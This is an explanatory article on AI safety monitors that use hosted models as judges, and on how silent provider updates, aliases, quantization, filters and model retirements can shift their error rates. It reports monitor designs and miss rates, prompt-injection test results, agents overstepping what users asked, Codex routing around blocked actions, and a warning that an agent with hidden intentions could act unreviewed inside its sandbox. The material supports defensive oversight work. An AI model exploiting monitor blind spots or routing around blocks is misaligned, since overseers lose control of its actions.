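# Using an AI model as a safety monitor when its provider can change it without notice

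## How a model-based safety monitor works

Companies that run an AI model often use a second model to monitor it. The second model, the judge, reads what the first has written or is about to do, compares it with a description of what counts as harmful, and returns a score or a verdict. If the score passes a limit, an alarm goes off and a person or a program responds. Chat products use judges to catch abuse and dangerous instructions. Coding agents, which run commands on real machines, use them to stop unrequested deletions, leaked passwords and other damage.

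The judge is one part of the safety monitor. The monitor also includes the choice of what to show the judge, the rubric (the written or learned rules it applies), the score threshold that triggers an alarm, and what happens after an alarm. Many operators build most of this themselves and rent the judge from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, calling it over the internet through an API (a programming interface). The company can then change the judge while everything the operator built stays the same.

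### One response through the pipeline

OpenAI's moderation service, for example, can run in the same request as the model it monitors, an option that OpenAI's *Release Notes* listed by early June 2026. A developer requests a reply from GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's current models, and adds a field naming a moderation model, `omni-moderation-latest`. In OpenAI's sample code, the prompt asks for a brief refusal to a user who wants instructions for making a weapon. GPT-6.2 Astra writes the refusal. The moderation model scores the prompt and the reply separately, and the developer's program receives the reply with both sets of scores.

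Each set contains an overall flag (true or false), a true-or-false answer for each of 13 categories such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. Relying on the flag means accepting OpenAI's threshold, but an operator who wants a stricter one can use the scores instead, for example by holding every reply that scores above 0.4 for self-harm. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and an upgrade could change what a score of 0.4 means and therefore which replies the rule holds.

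The moderation scores don't stop a harmful reply by themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra generates its text regardless of the scores, and the operator's program has to decide whether to show the reply, withhold it or send it to a person for review. If the program streams the reply, the scores arrive after the last word, when the user may already have read it all. The moderation step can also return an error instead of scores, so the program needs a rule for that too.

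The scores can be misleading. An image sent without text gets a 0 in every category that covers only text, including hate and harassment, and that 0 looks the same as the score of an image the model examined and found harmless. The service checks the arguments an agent passes to its tools but not the tools' names or descriptions. An appropriate refusal to help with a weapon can also be flagged because it mentions the weapon.

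### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

The moderation model is a classifier that learned its categories from examples. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) explains that it is built on GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data as a mixture that includes real-world content with identifying details removed, expert labels and synthetic examples. Because the model learned its rubric in training, an operator can move the threshold but can't rewrite the categories.

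To build a prompted judge, the operator puts a rubric, written in ordinary prose, in the prompt of a general-purpose model. The operator can then change the rules by editing a text file, whereas a classifier might need new training data. The drawback is that the verdict depends on how a particular model interprets the rubric, and that model's successor may interpret it differently.

The operator still has to test either kind of monitor, even when accuracy figures have been published. OpenAI reports the moderation model's accuracy in each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The figures range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. They summarise performance over all possible thresholds, so they don't show how much harmful content the model misses at a threshold of 0.4. The tests also date from September 2024, long before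 GPT-6.2 Astra existed.

A general model isn't always the better detector. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared prompted general models with a trained detector on a narrower problem, agents that report success when they have failed. Its results are evidence about honesty in reporting, and only indirectly about harm. The trained detector was tiny. It weighted the words in an agent's transcript and fed them to a set of decision trees. When each method could flag 10% of transcripts for human review, the detector found 72% of the false successes. The best prompted judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%, hardly better than the 10% that random flagging would find. The detector took about a millisecond per transcript and the judge about four seconds. But half of the detector's flags were false alarms, and a detector that relies on vocabulary may well do worse on agents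 that write differently.

### Blocking an action before it runs

A monitor can often score a reply before the user sees it, and the operator can then withhold it. An agent's actions, such as deleting a database, can be harder to undo, so many monitors for agents check actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's own deployed monitor of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user for approval before risky steps. Users were accepting 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a model judges these steps instead of the user.

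File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the judge, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the judge, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The judge first gives a one-token answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, the same model reasons step by step before making a final decision. A blocked command goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the human to step in.

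Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first look alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With the second look added, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary calls and let through 17% of the dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger and then mistaken something the user had said for permission. (With 52 cases, 17% means about nine misses, so the figure is a rough one.)

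A monitor with a 17% miss rate can still catch far more dangerous commands than human reviewers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on their own code, but engineers would have to be much more careful to close that gap.

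OpenAI has a similar monitor for its own coding agent, Codex, and the judge may see little of the agent's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that out of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and ran without review. The judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On synthetic tests, the judge refused 90.3% of overeager actions. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent with hidden intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the judge does not review actions. The safety monitor would miss harm done there even though the judge made no error.

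OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what to show the judge. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer normally sees the agent's visible messages and tool output, both of which Anthropic strips out. Tool output helps a judge check, for instance, whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. Anthropic knowingly gives up that check, and reports that adding the agent's messages and tool results made its judge worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic later commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test both products on the same 72 scenarios, in which the agent reads material containing an attacker's instructions. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. This result can't settle what a judge should see, because the agents also differed. Without a judge, 0.09% of attacks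 succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reviewing afterwards

Blocking delays every action the judge reviews. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and suggests running the check in parallel with the agent when speed matters more. Other monitors read the record while the agent keeps working. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that examines an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and can send the operator an alert or, in some setups, stop the conversation. By then the action may be complete, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. A late review can still look at a whole sequence of steps, some of them harmless on their own, and limit the damage that follows.

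### Error rates and the number of alarms

Under any design, the judge can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it passes as safe. Its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. To know how many alarms to expect, an operator also needs the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful.

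Suppose an operator's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 50 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.05%. If the judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches 45 of the harmful actions and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 harmless actions, which is about 1,000. The operator's reviewers therefore get about 1,045 alarms a day, and about one in 23 is real.

In general, for *N* actions with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*,

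alarms = *N* × [*b* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

When *b* is this small, nearly all the alarms come from the second term, so the daily total depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and hardly at all on the miss rate. If the judge stopped catching harmful actions altogether while its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the total would drop from 1,045 to about 1,000, which would look the same as a slightly quiet day.

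### Snapshots, aliases and an unnoticed update

How long those two rates stay the same depends partly on whether the operator uses a snapshot or an alias for the judge. A snapshot is one fixed version of a hosted model. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists a snapshot, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that OpenAI updated another alias, `chat-latest`, on October 7, 2026 and again on November 24.

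A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its snapshot names between the two versions. A product feature can also behave like an alias. Auto mode launched with Sonnet 4.6 as its judge and has kept its name, but Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default judge for the requests that Claude Code sends.

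A change like this can improve the monitor. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more context about the code it was protecting. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But when Apollo tested the new version on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

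If the operator calls the judge through an alias, an update could also shift its errors in the opposite direction. For example, the miss rate could rise to 30% and the false-alarm rate fall to 0.5%, even though the agents behave exactly as before.

| Per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 45 | 35 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 500 |
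| All alarms | about 1,045 | about 535 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.3% | 6.5% |

Three times as many harmful actions now get through, but the dashboard doesn't show them, because an action that the judge passes raises no alarm. The queue is half as long and the reviewers waste less of their time, so the product looks safer to anyone watching the dashboard. If the monitor calls in a human only after several blocks in a row, as auto mode does, a more lenient judge will also call the human less often. Auto mode's second look also accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. But Anthropic made that trade on purpose, with labelled examples that showed both kinds of error, while the operator in the example has only the alarm count.

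A rented monitor has two other weaknesses, which would remain even if its provider never changed it. In both auto mode and Auto-review, the judge and the agent come from the same company. The judge may favour the agent by rating work like its own above equally good work from other models (self-preference). It may also share the agent's mistakes (correlated errors), in which case it is most likely to let through the harmful actions that the agent fails to recognise as harmful.

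## What a provider can change behind a model name

An operator who uses a provider's model as a judge sends the provider a model name, a prompt and an item, and gets a score back. The provider controls almost everything that happens in between. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides what the provider controls into layers. The model layer is the weights, which are the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and the numerical precision at which the provider runs them. The system layer is the software and settings around the weights, such as hidden instructions, content filters, routing between models and limits on how long the model may reason. The surface layer is the product that delivers the model, so a chatbot and an API can behave differently under the same model name.

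A change in any layer is a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and date. Providers had announced many of the changes that surprised developers, so those changes weren't silent in this sense. The developers had missed the announcement or believed that the model name they used couldn't be switched to a different version.

The documented cases are good evidence that providers make such changes. However, they mostly concern coding, mathematics and general conversation, and they include no measurements of a judge's miss rate before and after the change, so the effect on a judge is an inference.

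### New weights under an old name

When a provider retrains or replaces a model, a prompted judge may apply the same rubric differently, and a trained classifier will score the same items differently. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model raised its average area under the precision-recall curve on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Such a gain doesn't guarantee a better monitor for an operator who uses a fixed threshold, because the measure depends only on how the model ranks items, not on which scores cross the threshold.

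Suppose a new classifier ranks every item exactly as the old one did but gives each a score 20% lower:

new score = 0.8 × old score.

If a provider replaces a classifier with one that gives every reply 0.8 times its old score, the ranking of replies and the area under the curve stay the same. But an operator who holds every reply scoring above 0.4 now holds only those that the old classifier would have scored above 0.5, because 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the old classifier scored 10% of harmful replies below 0.4 and another 12% between 0.4 and 0.5, the miss rate rises from 10% to 22%. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would restore the old behaviour. Real upgrades also change the ranking, so finding a new threshold takes labelled examples.

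OpenAI warns developers in its moderation guide that its planned upgrades may require them to recalibrate policies based on category scores. But its information note of June 2, 2026 still describes the snapshot of September 26, 2024, which leaves about twenty months with no documented successor. OpenAI may have changed nothing in that time, or it may have made changes without documenting them. An operator who uses `omni-moderation-latest` should plan for an upgrade, but has no good grounds for attributing past odd scores to one.

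DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has changed the model behind a name much more often. Its *Change Log* lists ten releases behind the name `deepseek-chat` between May 2024 and December 2025. These releases moved the name from version 2 of the company's model to version 3.2, and two of them came seven days apart in September 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

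Most of the ten entries list better results in coding, mathematics or general ability. None lists how well the model recognises harmful content, which the operator of a judge would want to know. Some of the smaller improvements could still affect a judge. The May 2024 release raised a score for following instructions from 63.9% to 77.6%, and the share of outputs that a program could read as JSON, a common data format, from 78% to 85%. Many monitors ask the judge for its verdict in JSON, so such an upgrade would change how often they got a usable verdict.

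A provider can also change the model behind a name that includes a version number. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-v4-flash` with one of the same architecture and size, redoing only the post-training. Developers typically use this later stage of training to shape how a model follows instructions and what it refuses, so it is the stage most likely to affect how a judge applies a rubric. Six weeks later, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash.

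### Google's redirected names

Google has redirected model names that included a date. It released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in April 2025. According to Google's record of API changes, on May 6 it released a successor ending in `05-06` and pointed the older name at the new model. *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro (I/O Edition) with coding upgrades* (Li, 2025) reproduces the announcement, in which Google told developers that "no action is required" to use the improved version. On June 26 Google redirected both names to `gemini-2.5-pro`.

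The new model was no improvement for some developers. The forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* describes an app that turned survivors' accounts of rape and other trauma into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. After the May update, the model refused to engage with these accounts even with every content filter turned off. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* names Jack Darcy as a developer of such apps. He said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used them. Other developers complained that their prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were running on a different model.

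Google would presumably have defended the redirect on the grounds that the model was a preview. One of its critics in the forum conceded that the preview policy technically allowed the redirect, and another participant thought that nobody should have used the model in production. Google's terms in early 2025 explicitly allowed it to swap experimental models without prior notice. The status of the `03-25` endpoint was less clear, because it was labelled "preview" and Google charged for it. Google confirmed that it knew of the complaint about refusals but hadn't explained the cause when Techzine reported the story. Google now promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model, and two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" alias.

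The complaints are anecdotal, and nobody published a refusal rate for the two versions, but they are more relevant to a judge's work than any coding benchmark. A judge regularly has to read descriptions of violence and abuse. If a new version won't engage with them, the monitor receives a refusal instead of a score. The second redirect seems to have been harder to notice. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer reported that the model's style, detail and correctness had all declined, and asked whether Google had silently replaced it. A reply confirmed the redirect and linked to the change log.

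Google has also redirected stable model names to different models. Its documentation says that stable models "usually don't change" and gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as an example. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to `gemini-3.6-flash`. The same day, it began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which had become generally available only eight weeks earlier, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. In March 2026, it had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and kept the name working by pointing it to version 3.1.

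Rerouting requests to another model keeps customers' software running, and most customers probably prefer that to an outage, but the preference is less obvious when the model is a monitor's judge. If the provider switched the old model off, the monitor would fail with an error and somebody would investigate. After rerouting, the monitor keeps returning plausible scores from a judge the operator has never tested.

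### How much two versions can differ

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known attempt to measure such differences. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The first version of the paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took these declines as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

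The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon found problems with that reading. The June version had begun to wrap its code in the marks that tell a chat window to display text as code. The test counted code with these marks as failing to run, without checking whether the code itself was correct. Every number in the first prime test was also prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues had still found real changes in behaviour between two snapshots, and the added marks would have broken a program that ran GPT-4's code directly.

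Both problems could arise with a judge. New formatting around a verdict could stop the operator's program from reading it. If an operator tests a judge only on harmful items, a new version that flags everything will look like a great improvement, and one that has become more lenient about everything will seem to have lost the ability to recognise harm.

### Precision and hardware

A provider can also change a judge's scores without retraining the model. Large models are expensive to run, so providers commonly save money through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding slightly changes the model's calculations. This may make no difference in a clear case, but it could reverse the verdict in a close one. For example, a judge that gives a one-word answer may put the probability of "block" at 51% and of "allow" at 49%, so a small error is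 enough to change its answer. If about as many verdicts flip in each direction, the number of alarms stays about the same while different items get through.

Faults in the serving equipment can do more damage. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs lowered that quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. In the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips corrupted some outputs of Sonnet 4 and two Opus models. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. It disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next words, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost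 two weeks.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the API among the affected services, so the bugs reached customers who called the models directly. One bug had been active since August 5, about a month before Anthropic opened the incident. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality on purpose because of demand, and nothing in the published account contradicts it, but an operator would have had the same problem whether or not the change was deliberate. A fixed snapshot wouldn't have helped, because the faults were in the equipment that ran it. With one request in six going wrong, a judge might have scored an item properly and then scored it badly a minute later, and an operator who re-checked a suspicious verdict might have found nothing wrong.

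### Instructions, reasoning, routing and filters

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse without changing the models or the API. Users complained for weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the product.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence at medium, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without its record of why it had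 chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on April 10. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) telling Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

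All of this concerned coding quality, and Anthropic reports no effect on the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. Similar changes could still affect a judge. Reasoning can greatly change both of a judge's error rates, as auto mode's second look did, although the two looks also had different instructions, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. A cap on words could cut a judge's reasoning short. The memory bug would affect a judge that follows an agent through a long session, but would hardly affect one that starts afresh with each action.

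These changes did not affect operators who called the API directly, because they write their own system prompts and can set the reasoning effort. Operators who rely on a ready-made monitoring feature leave those choices to the provider. Software written by operators who call the API directly can still contain the same kind of bug.

Anthropic took a long time to find the causes, even with full access to its own systems. The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the product than its customers. One commenter quoted there asked Anthropic at least to tell users when the system prompt changes. Another user said that Claude Code passes some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users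 expect, and that only the detailed logs show it. The user argued that a person at the keyboard can notice the drop in quality, but that in an automated pipeline nobody sees it until several tasks later. The same concern applies to a safety monitor, which is also an automated pipeline.

If a provider routed some of a judge's requests to a smaller model, the judge's miss rate would depend on which items the smaller model received. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that reveals in its API responses how it routed a request. The model name in a response is only what the provider reports.

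Providers add filters to stop their models from reading or writing harmful material, but a judge has to read such material. In November 2026, DeepSeek introduced an optional safety check that reviews a model's input and output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Such a check makes sense for a public chatbot, but on a judge's requests it would be most likely to withhold the score when the item was most dangerous. If the operator's program treats a missing score as safe, the worst content gets through. Treating a missing score as an alarm may keep the monitor working, but reviewers would no longer see the judge's assessment.

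Sometimes a provider also withdraws a setting that operators use to keep a judge's verdicts consistent. Developers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero so that the same item gets the same verdict. In July 2026 Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones in the Gemini API. Where the setting still works, it only reduces random variation within one version of the model, and the provider can still replace that version.

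### The same model from different hosts

Many models are available from several companies. An operator can use Claude through Anthropic or Amazon's Bedrock service, and OpenAI's models through OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure. A model with the same name may behave differently on each. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a judge that works well on OpenAI's API could have some of its scores blocked on Azure. Abraham and Bucknall also compared seven hosts of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Together AI states that it runs the model in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but the other six hosts, including Groq, don't disclose the precision they use.

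Hosts also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was about eleven months. An operator may therefore be able to compare an old judge with its successor by running the old one on another host, provided that host's filters and numerical precision don't change the old judge's verdicts.

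Google handled its `03-25` model differently on at least two endpoints and perhaps three. On May 6, 2025, it redirected the paid preview in the Gemini API to the new version. The next day a user reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the free experimental endpoint still named the old version in its responses. This fits Google's record, which lists the experimental model as shut down only on June 26. A participant in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), wrote that the old model was still available on Vertex, Google's cloud platform, weeks after the redirect, but Google hasn't confirmed this. Google also offers aliases on Vertex that always move to the latest stable model. An operator who had tested a judge on one of these endpoints would have learned little about when the others would change.

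### What an outsider can check

Abraham and Bucknall mainly wanted to find out how much of this an outsider can see. In August 2026 they published a scorecard covering the seven hosts and nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It has 29 questions for the companies and four more for the hosts. One of them did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quotation for each score. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. Whenever every company scored zero on a question, they searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

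| What the company provides | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
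| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

A minority of the companies in the paper document changes in the behaviour of an existing model. The paper is inconsistent about the exact number, which is four in its text and three in the score printed beside it, and none of its tables includes the item. Most changelogs cover new models and prices far better than changes to existing models.

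Because there was only one scorer, the counts in the middle of the table could easily shift by one or two. The zero at the bottom is more reliable, because the authors looked for a counterexample and a single good one would have overturned it. They note that the scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a company changes its models more often than others. A high count has limits too. All nine companies put versions or dates in their model names, but DeepSeek and Google have both pointed such names to different models.

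OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results by category of harm for models called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers could choose the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't state which snapshot produced the results. Operators who chose GPT-5 as a judge based on that report couldn't confirm that the results applied to the model they were using. Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

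The model behind a chatbot is even harder to identify. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot runs. An operator who tries out a rubric in the chatbot before putting it into the monitor may be testing a different model from the one the monitor uses, with different hidden instructions.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the deployed files. Altering the files changes the hash. Old versions stay available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files the hash identifies, and to run them on working equipment.

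## Choosing an updating, pinned or self-hosted judge

An operator can't see most of these changes but can choose how exposed to them to be. An updating judge is called through an alias, and the provider decides when to replace the model behind it. A pinned judge runs on a named snapshot until the provider retires it. A self-hosted judge uses open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download, and runs on machines the operator owns or rents.

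| | Updating judge | Pinned judge | Self-hosted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The provider can replace the model at any time | The weights should stay the same, but filters and serving software can change | The operator controls the weights and the software |
| Detection quality | Follows the provider's upgrades, for better or worse | Known from testing, but ages | Ages too, and may start behind the best hosted models |
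| Cost | Per token, and a new model may use more tokens | Per token, plus new tests at each retirement | Hardware and staff, even when traffic is low |
| Notice | Short, if the provider promises any | From two weeks to six months in most cases | Not needed |
| Retirement | The name usually outlives the model | Often a little over a year after release | When the operator decides |

### The case for automatic updates

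A frozen judge keeps its known faults. When Anthropic improved auto mode's monitor against Apollo Research's attacks, users got the improvements automatically, while an operator with a frozen copy of the old monitor would still have the higher miss rate. Once someone publishes a way past a snapshot, attackers can keep using that method until the operator replaces the snapshot.

The monitored model changes too, and people find new ways to misuse it. A judge that did well on last year's agent may never have been trained or tested on this year's tools or longer plans. OpenAI's 2024 moderation snapshot has this problem, since it now scores replies from GPT-6.2 Astra. If a small operator also has no labelled examples and nobody to run tests, pinning mostly means keeping an ageing judge, and the provider's newest model may well be the better choice.

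The case would be stronger if newer models were reliably better judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on quality scoring, where the judge mostly had to pick the better of two answers. It did not test harm detection. The paper compared four successive releases of M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. In nine comparisons of consecutive releases, accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The paper also compared four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. Going from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on one set of examples from 46.3% to 61.7%, but on another set the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one (76.9% against 77.9%).

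Updates may still be useful despite these results. The first set had only 419 examples, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of two points, and several such gains would add up. MiniMax also trained the M2 series mainly for agent work, which may do little for judging. But an operator can't assume that a release with better coding scores will also be a better judge.

### The case for pinning

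With a pinned judge, the error rates an operator measured last month probably still hold this month. If the number of alarms suddenly falls, a change in the model's weights is probably not the cause. An auditor who doubts a verdict from March can send the same item to the same snapshot in June. The operator also decides when to move to a newer version and can test it first.

However, a pinned name fixes only the weights, and customers have to take the provider's word for that. Anthropic's server bugs in 2025 affected customers who had pinned a snapshot, and a provider can change a filter without changing the model's name. Usage policies can also change. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies ties its content policy to a model version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply one policy to the whole service, so a revision also applies to customers on old snapshots. A stricter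 policy could therefore affect a judge even if the model stays the same.

### Notice and retirement terms in late 2026

Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to qualify for six, and the announcement included no reason.

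OpenAI gave six months' notice for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which shuts down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed `gpt-5.6-sol` as the recommended replacement, but by November OpenAI was recommending `gpt-6.1-sol`. An operator who spent the summer testing `gpt-5.6-sol` can still use it, but will probably have to move again sooner than one who switches to `gpt-6.1-sol`.

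Providers also retire dedicated safety models. In October 2025 OpenAI shut down its text-only moderation model, along with the names `text-moderation-latest` and `text-moderation-stable`. Judges that operators have fine-tuned from OpenAI models, by training them further on their own examples, are harder to replace. They shut down with their base models, and from January 6, 2027 OpenAI's customers can't start new self-serve training jobs, so operators may be unable to train successors there.

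According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. Anthropic gave about six months' notice in the first half of 2025, but only 60 to 62 days in its five retirement announcements in 2026. One of them retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Requests to a retired model fail with an error, and the best prompted judge in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* ran on Sonnet 4.5, so nobody can now repeat its result on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic emails customers who use an affected model on that API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. It also publishes earliest possible retirement dates. For Sonnet 4.6, the original judge in auto mode, that date is February 17, 2027.

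Google's terms depend on which of its services the operator uses. On the Gemini API, it reroutes requests to a newer model, sometimes with little warning. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said they were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on November 2 and began routing its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, deprecated it on December 1 and will route its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks after the release.

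Under terms that Google Cloud published in the first half of 2026, requests to a retired model on its platform typically return an error. On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash as supported, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for both names. A judge with the same pinned name could therefore be a different model on each service. Google Cloud also blocks new users from a model a month before it retires, so an auditor who had never used the old judge could no longer start testing it.

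Rerouting can change the cost of a judge as well as its verdicts. Argon and Carbon have the same prices, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, but Google warns that Carbon may think for longer on complex tasks. A judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 for each of 100,000 actions a day would cost $1,000 a day at those prices. If its successor writes 300 tokens per action, the cost rises to $1,400 a day, and each action held for a verdict may also wait longer. Gemini Decision 1, which Google released in November, avoids the cost of output tokens because it makes yes-or-no and rubric decisions without writing any, but the operator presumably gets no written reasoning to check.

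The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash also removed prefilled turns, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer. Some operators use them to make a judge begin with its verdict. Such a judge may stop working after the switch, but at least its operator can then see that something has changed.

### Running the judge yourself

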